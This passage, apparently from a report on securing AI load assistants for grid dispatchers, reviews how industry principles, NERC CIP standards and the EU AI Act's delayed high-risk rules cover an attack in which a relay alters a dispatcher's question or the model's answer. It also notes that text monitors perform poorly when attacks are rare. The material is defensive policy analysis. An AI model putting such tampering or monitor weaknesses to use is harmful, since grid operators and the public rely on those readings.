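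The illustrated procedure follows the principles on logging, one-way data flow and fallback. The principles also recommend training staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, which for the load means independent meters, and comparing the expected number of false alarms with the number of real events. The same comparison makes a text monitor look very weak when attacks are rare.

The principles identify prompt injection as a risk and recommend encryption and access controls, but they do not recommend binding an answer to its question. A company could follow all of them and still accept a genuine answer to an altered question. The document also states that it imposes no requirements.

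### Binding rules in North America and Europe

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) are mandatory for companies registered with NERC. FERC, the US energy regulator, described them in a June 2026 filing as results-based, with each company free to choose its technology and method. A company could therefore use signatures and direct readings to help it comply, but the standards do not prescribe them. According to Certrec's *Most Significant NERC CIP Updates for 2026*, one update due that year, CIP-012-2, protects real-time data that control centres exchange. This helps with readings from a neighbouring control centre but does not cover a dispatcher's exchange with a model.

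The standards are changing, though mostly for other reasons. In March 2026 FERC approved 11 modified standards that let companies adopt virtualisation, in which several software-defined machines share the same hardware. NERC reviewed the standards against newer risks in its CIP Roadmap of January 2026, and *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) lists AI and cloud services among those risks. The American Public Power Association describes the roadmap's recommendations as possible changes to the standards, security guidance and continued monitoring of risks. NERC is also exploring a parallel "100-series" of standards for cloud and third-party systems, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026). Neither the roadmap nor the proposed series is binding yet.

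The EU's AI Act comes closer to describing the attack. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. A relay that rewrites an answer alters the output. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, which would cover part of the log.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, mainly because the technical standards that companies need in order to show compliance were not ready. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for critical infrastructure, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028,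 and high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030.

Even then, a load assistant may not count as high-risk. In electricity supply, the category covers AI that serves as a safety component. Cooley explains that the amended definition does not automatically include functions that only assist users, provided their failure poses no risk to health or safety. A vendor could argue that its assistant only answers questions and a dispatcher makes the decision. A regulator could reply that a false load figure can contribute to a blackout, which endangers people. The vendor's case would be stronger if control-room staff reread every figure from the source, and weaker if dispatchers act on summaries that nobody can check.

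A vendor that lawfully put a model of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling that model without the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A grid company that buys an assistant in 2027 may therefore have to secure these protections by contract. CISA suggests terms that would help, including requirements that the vendor disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice and give the operator a way to switch off AI features.
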